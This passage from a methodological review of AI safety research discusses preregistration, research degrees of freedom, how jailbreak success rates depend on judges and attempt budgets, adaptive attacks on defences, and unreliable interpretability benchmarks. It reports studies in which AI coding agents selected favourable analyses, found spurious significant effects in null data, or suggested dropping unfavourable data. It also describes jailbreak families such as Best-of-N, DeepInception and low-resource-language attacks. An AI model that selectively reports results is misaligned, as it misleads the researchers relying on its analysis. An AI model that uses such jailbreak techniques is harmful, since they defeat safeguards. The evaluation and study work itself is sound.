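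A researcher who makes two changes of this kind may well think of them as corrections. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, show how reasonable each step can sound. They invented a prediction method called AINET, which combines two existing techniques and which they did not expect to help. They preregistered a comparison on simulated patients. AINET did practically the same as the elastic net, the established method on which it is based, and no better than logistic regression. Then they set about making it look superior:

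1. They changed the simulated data so that few variables mattered and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression under some conditions.
2. They dropped the elastic net, which AINET still hardly improved on. The remaining rivals included a simpler method, a more flexible one and one of similar flexibility, so the selection looked balanced.
3. They reported only the conditions with little data for the number of variables. Journals ask authors to be concise, and the paper could describe AINET as a method designed for such conditions.

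The result was a method that seemed to outperform well-established competitors. Pawel and colleagues did this on purpose, but they argue that researchers can take the same steps in good faith, because people interpret ambiguous information in their own favour and are good at finding justifications. Changing the simulated data is also a normal way to learn where a method works, but it misleads readers when the authors leave out the original results. Peer reviewers can notice that an obvious rival is missing, but without a protocol they cannot know that the authors switched metrics.

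In AI safety, uneven scrutiny could have the same effect. Suppose a new defence does badly on one of five benchmarks. Its inventors read the test items, conclude that many of the supposedly harmful requests are harmless, and drop the benchmark. They may be right about the items, but they probably would not have read them if the defence had done well. The other four benchmarks may have similar faults that happen to help their method.

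Selection can also happen between teams, even when no team chooses its benchmarks selectively. Suppose sixteen teams each compare a method with an equally good rival on three benchmarks named in advance. On average, two of the teams will see their method win on all three by chance. If those two write papers and the other fourteen move on, readers will see only two clear successes. An unpublished protocol does nothing to prevent this, but a public registry would at least show that the other fourteen studies existed.

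### Cheap reruns and more choices

The problem affects statistics and machine learning in general, but language models make it worse because researchers can easily make another attempt and have more things to vary. Experiments on people also leave researchers many choices, but each new attempt requires recruiting and paying participants. With AI agents, as Vaccaro points out, researchers can search through many versions with little effort and without leaving any trace in the paper.

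Vaccaro's anchoring simulation needed only six choices to reach its 2,430 specifications: nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The anchoring scores ranged from below zero, which is the opposite of anchoring, to above 1. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

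Some of that range may reflect real differences, since nine models can differ in how easily a number sways them, and an effect may appear for one question but not another. The simulation therefore doesn't establish that most of the variation is noise, and its extremes are weak evidence of how often a careful researcher would reach the wrong conclusion. But real differences between models are just as useful as noise to a researcher who wants to report three models that agree.

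As a rough estimate, a team that tests an attack on four benchmarks, with 200 requests per benchmark and five prompt templates, needs 4,000 responses, which cost $40 at one cent each. Trying a second or third judge is cheaper because the team can rescore the responses it already has. Attack success rates vary with the choice of benchmark, requests, template and judge. Safety fine-tuning costs more because each new version of the method needs a training run, but testing a finished model on another benchmark is as cheap as it is for an attack.

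A team can select a favorable result even without changing the specification, because language models usually generate their answers with some randomness. If the success rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points above the average. A team that compares its own best run with a single run of the rival gains those 2.3 points without changing its method.

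Vaccaro cites Horton and colleagues, who doubted in 2023 that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who distrusts a result can run other versions. Vaccaro replies that cheap reruns make a written commitment more necessary, because cost no longer limits how many versions researchers can try. Sharing the code doesn't solve the problem, since it lets others reproduce only the version the authors kept, and reviewers with a deadline rarely try the alternatives.

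Vaccaro has the better argument about what readers can infer from a paper on its own, but Horton and colleagues are right that cheap reruns also help critics. If the benchmarks are public and the models still available, an outsider can run the missing combinations for about the same $40, which is seldom possible with a clinical trial. Low cost also weakens preregistration. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that researchers can run a released model as often as they like before they register anything.

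### When AI agents run the analysis

Researchers increasingly leave analysis to AI agents, which can try many versions in the time a person needs for one. Agents sometimes select favourable results without being told to, depending on the agent and the task.

The strongest evidence for this comes from *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026). They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, where the programme had no effect on anything. They gave the data to four frontier agents and asked for a "compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a statistically significant effect in 54% to 98% of cases, whereas an analysis fixed in advance would do so in about 5%.

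The agents could find a significant result without an elaborate search because the data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. If these 18 measurements were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in 1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60% of datasets. Nobody told the agents to look for significance, but asking them for a compelling finding and inviting them to explore the data freely was close to doing so. The result is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to a common kind of request than of what they do when asked for a neutral comparison.

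Gunsilius and colleagues also measured selection directly by rerunning an agent on random subsets of the same data and recording whether it chose the same analysis more often when that analysis looked favourable. With data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, although it had explicitly tried to limit its search. With data on minimum wages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same specification throughout. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they considered, but this did not solve the problem because they chose which analyses to count after looking at the data.

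Other studies found less selection, or a different kind. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two agents to pick whichever defensible approach gave the result closest to a hypothesis. One agent changed only its final verdict. The other reported significant results in the hypothesised direction less often than before (5.0% instead of 15.8%). *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the code and model calls behind two agent-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had dropped marketable claims and reported negative ones instead. Two papers are too few to establish how agents usually behave.

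An agent can also choose benchmarks badly without favouring anyone. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested a system called Agent Laboratory by giving it a list of 20 benchmarks. It chose the first four about 80% of the time under each of two prompts. It chose before it had any results, so the choice did not depend on them, but whoever wrote the list largely determined which benchmarks it used.

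The person instructing an agent may matter more than the agent's own tendencies. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. Staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as removing the data from unfavourable days. Previously, human analysts had only limited time for such searches. The company now audits finished sessions for analyses that someone added after seeing the results.

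Researchers can reset an agent and run it again on different data, which they can't do with a human analyst. Gunsilius and colleagues use these reruns to estimate how much selection has exaggerated a result and to correct the p-value. In their simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. It works only if the agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often and the researchers write the prompt without having seen the data. It can't account for a team that reads the agent's first result, rewords the prompt and runs the agent again.

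## Comparisons of red-teaming methods

A researcher shouldn't rerun an analysis until it gives the desired result, but an attacker is supposed to keep trying until something works. To compare attacks fairly, researchers therefore have to specify how many attempts each one gets, as well as what counts as success. Papers that report attack success rates often leave one or both unclear.

### The judge and the number of attempts

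A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, include both the judge and the number of attempts in their definition of the attack success rate (ASR). For n harmful requests and up to K attempts at each:

ASR(J, K) = (1/n) × Σᵢ max J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ), with the maximum taken over attempts t = 1 to K

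Here qᵢ is a request, yᵢₜ is the model's response on attempt t, and the judge J returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rate counts requests rather than attempts, so an attack that fails 89 times and works on the 90th scores the same as one that works immediately.

If each attempt at a request independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 1%, that chance rises from 1% for one attempt to 1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400, even though the attack itself is no better.

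The formula holds for a single request, but applying it to a whole test using the average p can give a badly wrong result. If every request has a 1% chance per attempt, 90 attempts succeed on about 60% of them. If one request in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but the success rate can never exceed 10%. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) account for this variation by assuming that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large K, the success rate is then approximately 1 − c × K^(−α), where c depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so the rate rises slowly. Using 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts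 to within 2 percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by 12.

Attacks' success rates rise at different speeds as attempts increase, so the number of attempts allowed can determine which attack ranks higher. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven attacks with the same limit on calls to the tested model. On one Llama model, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, TAP succeeded on 91.5% and Best-of-N on 96.0%. The order changed only because of the call limit, since the model, requests and judge were the same.

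He and colleagues count calls to the tested model because every attack has to make them, researchers can observe them, and providers restrict them. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead compares attacks at equal computing effort, which outsiders can only estimate for closed models. The choice of unit can change which method looks better. For example, ReNeLLM needed fewer than 4 calls to the tested model per request on average, but it made many calls to a second model that helped with the attack. The better unit is the one that would limit the attacker being studied.

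### One experiment, three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first judge, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third, the language model Qwen3-30B, scores whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

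| Attack family | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource language family came first under keyword matching and last under the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 responses to these attacks from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such responses contain no refusal, but they don't help anyone do harm. The judges also differ in more than strictness, since the classifier was much stricter than the model judge on DeepInception and much more lenient on low-resource languages.

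In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of attempts allowed for two attacks on the model Vicuna. Originally, the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%, but rewriting could collect up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When each could collect at most five, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. They had also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of attempts alone.

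The researchers then asked Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without any attack. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the model judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%.

The study covers three small models and one set of 50 requests, and nobody repeated the full experiment or checked the model judge against independent human labels. Qwen3-30B also helped run two of the attacks, and one of them, PAP, ranked first when Qwen3-30B was the judge. The ranking of the eight attacks therefore shouldn't be applied to other models. But a gap of 93 points between two judges over 150 cases is far too large to be due to chance.

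### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say that for a comparison to support its conclusions, the rates have to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each rate has to be a valid measurement of its quantity.

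Their main example of a comparison that fails the first condition comes from a 2023 paper, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, GCG. The 89% was the share of requests for which the best of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% came from one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a clinical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

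Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much attacks add to plain repetition. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks reported that the best one succeeded on 88% of 160 requests to a Llama 2 model, while most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests unchanged, 50 times each, with the model set to give varied answers, and succeeded on 83%. They used a different judge from the earlier study, so the 5-point difference means little. Still, a new attack that gets 50 attempts should have to do better than sending the unchanged request as many times.

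The second condition can fail because of the requests. Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have violated the provider's policy if the model had answered it.

It can also fail because of the judge. If the true success rate is α, the rate that the judge reports is, on average:

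TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Suppose two attacks each succeed half the time, and the judge labels 80% of the responses to each correctly. If its TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% for the first attack, the measured success rate is 60%. If they are 76% and 16% for the second, the measured rate is 46%. The first attack appears to lead by 14 points even though the judge is equally accurate on both.

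Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. Although researchers can't know these errors in advance, they can decide beforehand how people will check the judge.

### How good the judges are

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges against human labels on two datasets of 400 and 330 responses. JADES did best on both, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% and 95.2% of responses and wrongly counting 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. The JailbreakBench judge was right about 85.5% of the second dataset, but most of those responses were failures, and only 64.7% of the ones it counted as successes were real successes.

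Both datasets are in English, and each comes from the makers of one of the six judges. The makers of JADES built the first dataset, but JADES also ranked highest on the second, so being tested on its makers' own data doesn't explain its rank. Mu ran five of the judges on the same underlying language model, which makes the comparison of procedures fairer, but the released versions may perform differently.

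*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much less favourable, reporting that four common judges did little better than chance on responses to attacks. The researchers asked people to label only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals that judges handle well. This probably explains much of the difference from Mu's results. But borderline responses matter most when attackers make many attempts, because a single response wrongly marked as harmful is enough to count as a success. In one comparison, correcting for these false positives moved Best-of-N from first place to last.

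Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each. Real judges tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a judge that works well on single responses may be unsuitable for picking the best of 50.

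### The best setting and the typical setting

Most attacks have settings that researchers can vary. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose a measure of how far the best setting exceeds the average:

(best rate − mean rate) / best rate

It is 0 if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. They also report the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded. These are their results for the model Mistral-7B on 100 requests:

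| Attack | Settings tried | Best | Mean | Measure | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Bijection learning | 36 | 81% | 15.94% | 0.803 | 100% |

One could object that the average success rate doesn't matter because attackers will use the best setting. Maple and colleagues agree that the best setting's rate is worth reporting, but argue that it still understates the danger because different settings succeed on different requests and an attacker can try several. They are right, although trying 36 settings takes at least 36 attempts, and some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

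A weakness of the measure is that it depends on which settings the researchers include. In the bijection experiment, the six settings that share the best value of one parameter have a mean of 65.7%, and on those six alone the measure would be 0.19 instead of 0.80. That parameter value also switches off the transformation that defines the attack, so measuring how much the attack contributed to the 81% would require a test with unchanged requests. Maple and colleagues studied only two attack families, both on open models, so these gaps may not be typical.

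The wording of the attacker's instructions is also a setting that researchers choose. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 automated attacks, changing only the instructions and the model under attack. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm and less often when they defined harm. Because all the instructions came from five templates, it is hard to tell which feature was responsible. But a team that rewords only its own attacker's instructions after a bad result is making another data-contingent choice.

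### What a protocol could fix

Researchers can make most of these choices before they run anything. For Relay, the invented attack, the protocol might contain these entries:

| Choice | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of success | The response gives specific help with the harmful request. Avoiding a refusal is not enough. |
| Judge | A named model and version, with its prompt and score threshold. People who don't know which attack was used check 200 responses per attack, half of them accepted by the judge. |
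| Requests | A list of 150, from which two people have already removed any that a model could harmlessly answer. |
| Attempts | 50 responses from the tested model per request, for Relay, for each of the three rivals and for the unchanged request. |
| Stopping rule | Collect all 50 responses even after a success. |
| Settings | Nine listed settings per attack, including the instructions. Choose the best on separate requests and use only that one in the test. |

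Collecting all 50 responses costs more than stopping at the first success, but it lets the team report the success rate for every budget from 1 to 50. It also prevents the judge from influencing which responses the team collects. The test needs 150 × 50 × 5 = 37,500 responses per model. At one cent per response, it costs $375 per model and $6,000 for the 16 models in Relay's second experiment, plus the cost of any other models the attacks use.

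### Attackers who adapt

These entries specify how to score an attack, but a protocol can't always specify the attack itself in advance. This is a serious difficulty when testing a defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that existing attacks with default settings are not a sufficient test of a new defence, because their inventors adapted them to older defences. A real attacker would study the new defence and look for a way around it.

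In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, on thirteen published defences against inputs designed to mislead a model. They got around all thirteen, although the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that attackers always have to tune their approach to each one. More recently, twelve published defences for language models mostly failed under adaptive testing. A protocol that specified every step of the attack in advance would rule out the attacks most likely to succeed.

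A protocol for comparing red-teaming methods should fix in advance the choices that determine how the search is scored, such as the requests, the judge, the budget and the rule for success, so that they don't depend on the results. It should let attackers change course after each result, because real attackers do the same and this adaptation is part of the method being tested.

The defence has to stay fixed as well. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified, and likens a final attack of this kind to an evaluation on test data. If the inventors repair the defence afterwards, they need a new attack that takes the repair into account.

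The same paper objects to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. A defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. This is a good reason to choose a generous budget and state it in the conclusion. A test can support the claim that nobody broke the defence in 200 hours of work, but not the claim that the defence is secure. For commercial models, a limit on calls is less artificial, because providers can suspend accounts that send many harmful requests.

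A comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI gives some idea of what a fully specified search misses. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 candidate jailbreaks from a random search and 500 that experts had put together. They counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of misuse. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random candidates and 385 of the expert ones were universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. No candidate from either group was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

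The random search missed most of what the experts found, but the two approaches ranked the models' weaknesses similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of area and vulnerable model. A fully written-down search may therefore be good enough to rank weaknesses, even if it badly underestimates how easily an expert can exploit them. Neither approach adapted its candidates to the model's responses, so the zero success rates for the other two models don't show that those models would withstand an adaptive attacker.

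How much a defence proves by surviving a free search depends on who is searching. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this from the share of unsafe models that the attackers would break (q₁) and the share of acceptably safe models that they would break (q₀). When they fail, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of (1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁). If the attackers would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, the factor is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If they would break 85% of safe models instead, it is only 1.5. A protocol could help to estimate both rates by having the attackers also test a defence known to be weak and one believed to be strong, without telling them which is which.

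When a study compares red-teaming methods and lets operators search freely, it is again hard to separate the effect of the method from the operator's skill. The protocol can fix the number of operators, assign them to methods at random and give each the same number of hours. The analysis then has to count each operator, rather than each attempt, as one observation, because all of one person's attempts depend on the same skill.

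## Comparisons of interpretability methods

Nobody has a list of correct explanations of a language model, so interpretability researchers judge their methods by indirect measures, and they have a lot of freedom in choosing those measures. Attacks are easier to check, because anyone who doubts that one worked can read the model's response.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations (the numbers it computes at one layer for each word or piece of a word) as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. They hope each feature corresponds to one concept, such as baseball, and usually have a language model label each feature. Steering means changing the activations while the model writes, for example by turning up the baseball feature so that baseball appears in the answers. Circuit discovery is the search for a small set of the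 model's components, and the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour.

### The AxBench dispute

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared sparse autoencoders with other ways of getting a model to work a given concept into its answers. For each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists features with machine-written labels. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how closely it related to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

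score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The maximum is 2, and an answer with a 0 on any rating scores 0 overall. These are the averages for the larger model, Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model in words to include the concept | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small change to the activations | 0.77 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.59 |
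| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction that both detects and steers the concept | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the direction of the feature with that label | 0.17 |

Wu and colleagues conceded that poor feature labels explained part of the last result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and matched features to the tags that users had given the posts. With the "alcohol" feature turned up, a model asked to translate "good evening" into French answered correctly and added a reminder to drink responsibly. This answer scored 1.5 (concept 2, instruction 2, fluency 1). With the "China" feature turned up, a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, produced a guide to Beijing,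 which scored 0 because it ignored the instruction. On several forums, the features steered about as well on average as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

The two studies differ in more than the labels:

| Choice | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Features tested | 500 per layer, sampled from Neuronpedia | The 50 best matches of feature and tag per forum |
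| Labels | Written by language models | Tags chosen by forum users |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Intervention | Add the feature's direction | Set the feature to a fixed value |
| Steering strength | Best of 14 on five instructions, tested on five others | Best of 20 on 15 instructions, tested on five others, with repeated splits |
| Data for tuning | 10 concepts that are also in the test set | Layer 32 and seven forums |
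| Data kept out of tuning | The other 490 concepts | Layer 17 and four forums (chemistry, cooking, computer science, politics) |
| Team's own proposal | ReFT-r1 | The labelling method |

Jørgensen and Hansen set the steering strength for each feature, and Wu and colleagues write that they also chose it "independently for every concept" in AxBench. The two teams used different amounts of data to choose it. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, believe that AxBench used one value for all features, so they present the steering strength as a major difference.

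Feature selection probably matters more. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under their original labels, and the scores were about as low as in AxBench. Steering improved when they kept the original labels but used the features their own method had selected. Wu and colleagues had also tried selection, by looking for the feature that best detected each of their concepts, but it didn't improve steering, possibly because they had to find a feature for every concept on their list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any concept without a good match. AxBench tests whether a listed feature does what its label suggests, and the later paper tests whether some features can steer well. Both are reasonable questions, but showing that some features steer well doesn't refute the poor results in AxBench.

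The comparison with LoRA is the weakest part of the rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not run LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's original ones, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to follow than a machine-written description. LoRA might have scored higher on them too. LoReFT, the stronger fine-tuning method in AxBench, would also have been harder to match.

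Both teams had a stake in the outcome. Most of the AxBench researchers had earlier introduced LoReFT, and they tuned the methods that needed training but used ready-made sparse autoencoders. However, prompting, which nobody on the team had invented, did best, and 10 shared concepts out of 500 are too few to explain a gap of 0.9 points. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their labelling method by hand, inspecting the results and adjusting two settings until the concept ratings were good.

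Neither paper contains dated hypotheses, so all their claims are exploratory under the default rule for unlabelled work, but some are more certain than others. The claim that prompting steers better than sparse autoencoders is well supported for these models, since a team trying to rehabilitate sparse autoencoders also found this. The claim that sparse autoencoders can match fine-tuning is a hypothesis. The claim that the labelling method works on data not used to tune it comes closest to having had a real test, because Jørgensen and Hansen held out a layer and four forums. But they did not say beforehand what result would have counted as a failure, and they report that they couldn't steer a Llama model well with the same method.

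### Benchmarks that can't tell sparse autoencoders apart

Researchers more often compare sparse autoencoder designs with each other, and many use a collection of measures called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), who had helped build SAEBench, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The audit did not cover AxBench.

Chanin first scored the same sparse autoencoder five times with different random seeds. If the scores have standard deviation s, two single runs must differ by about 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.9s for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. For sae-probes, which measures how well a few features can classify text, this threshold is less than 0.01 on scores of around 0.8. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) switches off the features most relevant to one category, such as a profession, and checks that a classifier for that category degrades more than classifiers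 for the others. For one setting of TPP, the threshold is 0.083, while the average score is only 0.094.

At some settings, TPP also fell as training went on, so an untrained sparse autoencoder would score better than a trained one. The same happened with Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which measures how far switching off features removes a bias that researchers deliberately trained into a classifier. Chanin also tested SCR on artificial data, where the true features are known. A perfect sparse autoencoder scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 that Chanin had trained.

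The most practical test used four variants of one sparse autoencoder design, each trained with three seeds. On nine of the measures and settings, a different variant scored best with each seed. On any of these nine, a team that trained each variant once would have found a clear best variant, and another team with a different seed could have found a different one. Among sparse autoencoders this similar, rankings by different measures had an average correlation of only 0.08.

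Chanin advises against using TPP or SCR and finds sae-probes the most reliable. The tests of training and of similar variants used only one language model, and three seeds are few, but a measure that gets worse with training has an obvious problem despite these limits. The audit also shows that a protocol does not prevent a team from choosing a bad measure. If a team had named SCR as its deciding measure in advance, it could not have switched to a more favourable one, but its confirmatory test would have measured the wrong thing.

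### Thousands of ways to find a circuit

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the settings of circuit discovery instead of comparing finished methods. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale registered a grid of seven choices, with every option taken from published code. The choices included how to switch off a component, which metric to judge circuits by and how strict a threshold to apply.

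The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit is poor documentation if a second competent analyst would have found a conflicting one. Mahale therefore wrote a program that turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether it lies mostly in the model's early, middle or late layers.

Of the 15,840 specifications that ran, 7,561 gave a claim. The flip rate is the probability that two of these, drawn at random, give different claims:

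F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of specifications that gave a claim and n_c is the number that gave claim c. Suppose ten specifications give "early layers" five times, "late layers" three times and "middle layers" twice. Then:

F = 1 − (5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 1 − 28/90 ≈ 69%

In Mahale's data, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, that the circuit was large and mostly in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications. The second most common, that it was small and mostly in the late layers, came from 28.5%.

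| Pairs of specifications | Content of the claim | Share that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All | Location and size | 73.2% |
| Same metric | Location and size | 59.4% |
| All | Location only | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | Location and size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size | Location only | 27.1% |

The metric was the most influential of the seven choices, but most pairs still disagreed when it was fixed. Circuit size had a larger effect, but it was not counted among the seven because it results from them. Two analysts working independently would also arrive at different circuit sizes, so 73.2% describes their situation better than 27.1%. For someone who only wants to know where in the model the behaviour is located, 73.2% exaggerates the problem and 27.1% is more informative.

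The different circuits don't seem to be equally good descriptions of the same computation. Mahale checked which sentences each circuit completed correctly. Pairs of circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, almost exactly what their overall accuracy would produce by chance.

### What registration did for Mahale's study

Mahale fixed the thresholds before the main run and drafted one abstract for each possible outcome. The main hypothesis was that the flip rate would exceed 20%, which it easily did. Another was that the claims would be neither more nor less stable than claims from random circuits of the same sizes. Mahale reports this hypothesis as rejected. Without the advance record, readers couldn't have known that Mahale had predicted a different result.

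The comparison was flawed even though it had been registered. Across all sizes combined, the circuits that the tool found disagreed more often than random circuits (73.2% against 67.7%), which made circuit discovery look worse than chance. This happened because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model and so always leads to the same claim. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits disagreed less often than the random ones (27.5% against 42.3%). Mahale admits believing some of the misleading readings until the results were broken down by size.

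Another registered hypothesis was that claims differ more than the circuits' behaviour does. It met its threshold in the pooled data but missed it at six of the ten circuit sizes. Mahale reports both results, but a less careful researcher could have reported only the pooled one and still truthfully called it preregistered.

Registration also did not prevent the loss of more than half of the 18,480 planned specifications. One of the seven procedures for finding circuits crashed every time, which removed 2,640 specifications. A registered rule about acceptable circuits then removed 8,279 of the rest. The rule rejected 0.3% of the specifications under one metric and 78% under another, so the first metric supplied about half of the surviving data instead of a quarter. Mahale had seen this imbalance in a small trial and disclosed it before registering. Because the rule was fixed, nobody could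 drop inconvenient circuits one by one, but the flip rate is still based on an unbalanced set of specifications.

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared. The result is still a warning for researchers who want to compare two circuit-discovery methods, because they would face all these choices for each method, and agreeing on a metric would settle only some of them.

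### Tests against networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for its thousands of statistical tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

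The paper recommends a null test, in which researchers run the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network and see how often these score at least as well as the trained one. With B copies, of which k do as well or better, the p-value is:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies does as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. For many methods this test takes little compute, because it doesn't require retraining the model.

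The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Probes at every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers passed the test, though the other layers may still contain this information. High accuracy alone is not evidence that the model has learned a property, because even a randomised network passes on some information about the words it receives, and a probe can learn from that.

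Null tests would change how researchers compare methods. A probe that reaches 80% accuracy on a trained network and 60% on randomised copies has found much more that is due to training than one that reaches 85% and 84%. However, the choice of null gives researchers another degree of freedom. A fully randomised network is easier to beat than a half-trained one, and a team that picks the null after seeing the results can choose one that its method beats. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks authors to report the choice, but fixing it in advance would be safer.

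The paper itself calls the test a low bar. A larger concern, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, and all of them might pass. For example, Mahale's circuits were more consistent than random circuits of the same size, but still differed in location in 27% of pairs.

Some researchers would answer that an explanation only has to be useful. The paper correctly replies that a test of usefulness can also produce a winner by chance, but a strong, simple baseline already gives much of the protection that a null would. Prompting was that baseline in AxBench, and seeing that sparse autoencoders did worse required no theory of what features really are. The paper also exempts exploratory work from its framework, so its demands apply mainly to findings that authors present as established.

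### Registered and unregistered results in one paper

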